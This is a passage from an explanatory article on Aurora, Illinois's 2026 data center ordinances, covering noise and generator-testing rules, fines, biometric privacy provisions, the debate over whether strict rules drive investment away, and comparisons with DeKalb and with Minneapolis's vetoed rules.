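Centers that had zoning approval by March 25, 2026, do not have to meet the new design standards. CBS News reported that this exempted the five centers then in development and those already operating. The Daily Herald reported that two more developers had applied by the time of the vote. Under the operating ordinance, their projects would have to meet the standards unless they already had zoning approval.

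The City of Aurora's *Aurora Responsible Data Center Ordinance* (2026) gives existing centers some new duties. By April 1 each year, every center must report its energy and water use for the previous calendar year and submit independent noise tests for day and night. The city must publish the results by June 1. Centers may test generators only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., excluding holidays, with no more than two running at once.

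The city's summary also lists continuous vibration monitoring as a requirement for existing centers, but the operating ordinance does not include it. The requirement appears in the recommended zoning text for new centers, so the summary may have combined the two sets of rules.

CyrusOne's neighbors will benefit most immediately from the restriction on generator tests, which should prevent routine tests at night but does not reduce noise from chillers that run constantly. The annual noise tests will let the city compare the center's noise with the state's standards, but the new limits of 56 and 46 decibels do not apply to the center.

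Replacing old equipment could eventually make existing centers quieter. The ordinance says replacement generators and chillers must meet the new standards "for any Data Center Facilities developed after March 25, 2026". This could mean that all replacements must meet the standards written for new centers, or that only new centers have to comply when they replace something. The first reading would help CyrusOne's neighbors as its chillers wear out. Under the second, they would have to wait for the owner to rebuild, because the recommended zoning text applies the full standards to an existing center only if the owner demolishes and rebuilds at least half of a building's footprint.

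The city can fine a center up to $1,000 a day for each violation. A year-long violation would cost up to $365,000, about 0.1% of the price of CyrusOne's $350 million project. Survey respondents had worried that technology companies would treat fines as a cost of doing business, and their worry seems justified given these amounts. The ordinance also permits a court order to correct the violation, which would be a more serious threat.

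### Biometric privacy

The ordinance also covers biometric data, meaning fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, face or hand. Illinois has regulated companies' use of this data since 2008. Aurora copied much of the state law so that the protections would remain if the legislature repealed or weakened it.

A data center must get written consent before collecting biometric data and may not sell the data. It must destroy the data when it no longer needs it, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. A company officer must certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. If a center violates a person's rights, that person can sue for at least $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless.

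This part of the package has little to do with land use, and it may have little practical effect while the state law remains in force. City staff acknowledged that data centers' customers, rather than the data centers themselves, generally collect personal data. The ordinance also appears to contain a drafting error. It sends lawsuits to the "18th Judicial Circuit Court of Kane County", but Kane County is in the 16th circuit and the 18th covers neighboring DuPage County.

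### Would strict rules drive investment away?

On the night of the vote, one resident raised Franco's concern about investment again, asking what message the strictest data center regulations would send to anyone else thinking of building in Aurora. Meanwhile, the state was trying to attract the industry. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists a sales tax exemption and construction tax credits among Illinois's data center policies.

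City staff replied that developers look for clear, consistent rules and that a project meeting Aurora's standards could proceed with less risk. They added that the Chicago area had become one of the largest data center markets in North America despite Illinois's strict biometric law.

The reply is partly reasonable. Under the old rules a developer could get approval without a public vote, but the council could impose a sudden pause, as it did in 2025. Written standards make a sudden pause less likely, but they do not remove the uncertainty, because a project that meets every standard still needs the council's approval. The biometric law is also a weak comparison, since complying with it does not require a developer to buy batteries or find a site 1,500 feet from the nearest home.

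The shortage of land may matter more than either argument. If developers stop applying, it could be because few sites remain, and it would be hard to tell how much the cost of the standards contributed. It is unclear whether any developer had applied under the new ordinances by December 2026.

### CyrusOne, DeKalb and the state bill

The rules did not end the dispute over CyrusOne. In March, city officials said they were working with the company on the noise. Kevin Lennon of CME Group, which runs its financial exchange's trading systems at the center, told CBS News that the company took pride in being a good neighbor. Residents were still complaining in July 2026. The first full set of annual noise tests, which could show whether conditions have improved, is probably not due until April 2027.

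Howell's August article, *In data center hubs Aurora and DeKalb, two different approaches* (2026), contrasted Aurora's rules, among the strictest anywhere, with those of DeKalb, a smaller city to the west that "does not require much". Meta built a data center in DeKalb in 2023 that uses evaporative cooling, which Aurora would now prohibit.

DeKalb did cap that center's water use at 200,000 gallons a day. Under Aurora's ratio, a center could use that much only if its computers drew about 158 MW, so the cap is looser than Aurora's rule for a smaller center and tighter for a larger one. The cap also has a practical advantage because the city knows the most water it must supply, whereas Aurora's ratio allows water use to grow with the computers' power draw.

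Neither city can do much about electricity bills, the issue that worried Aurora's survey respondents most. On the night of the vote, Laesch called on the state to pass the Illinois POWER Act, a bill to strengthen oversight of large facilities' demand on the grid. It is unclear whether the legislature had passed it by December 2026. Aurora's rules can reduce the power a new data center wastes, but ensuring that its owner pays the full cost of serving it would require the state or PJM to change how large users pay for the grid.

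### Minneapolis: a veto at the end of the pause

Minneapolis gave itself about as much time as Aurora did to write permanent rules. Its pause took effect in May 2026 and was due to last until November. The council passed the rules, but the mayor vetoed them in November.

Overriding a veto takes nine votes on the 13-member council, two more than the pause received in June. It is unclear whether the council tried to override this one or whether the pause was still in force in early December.

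Since Minnesota allows pauses of up to a year, the city could argue that its pause can continue until May 2027. A developer could answer that any extension, even within the first year, needs one of the grounds listed in the statute, which do not include a mayor's veto. If the pause lapsed without new rules, the city would have to review new data centers under the zoning it had set out to replace.
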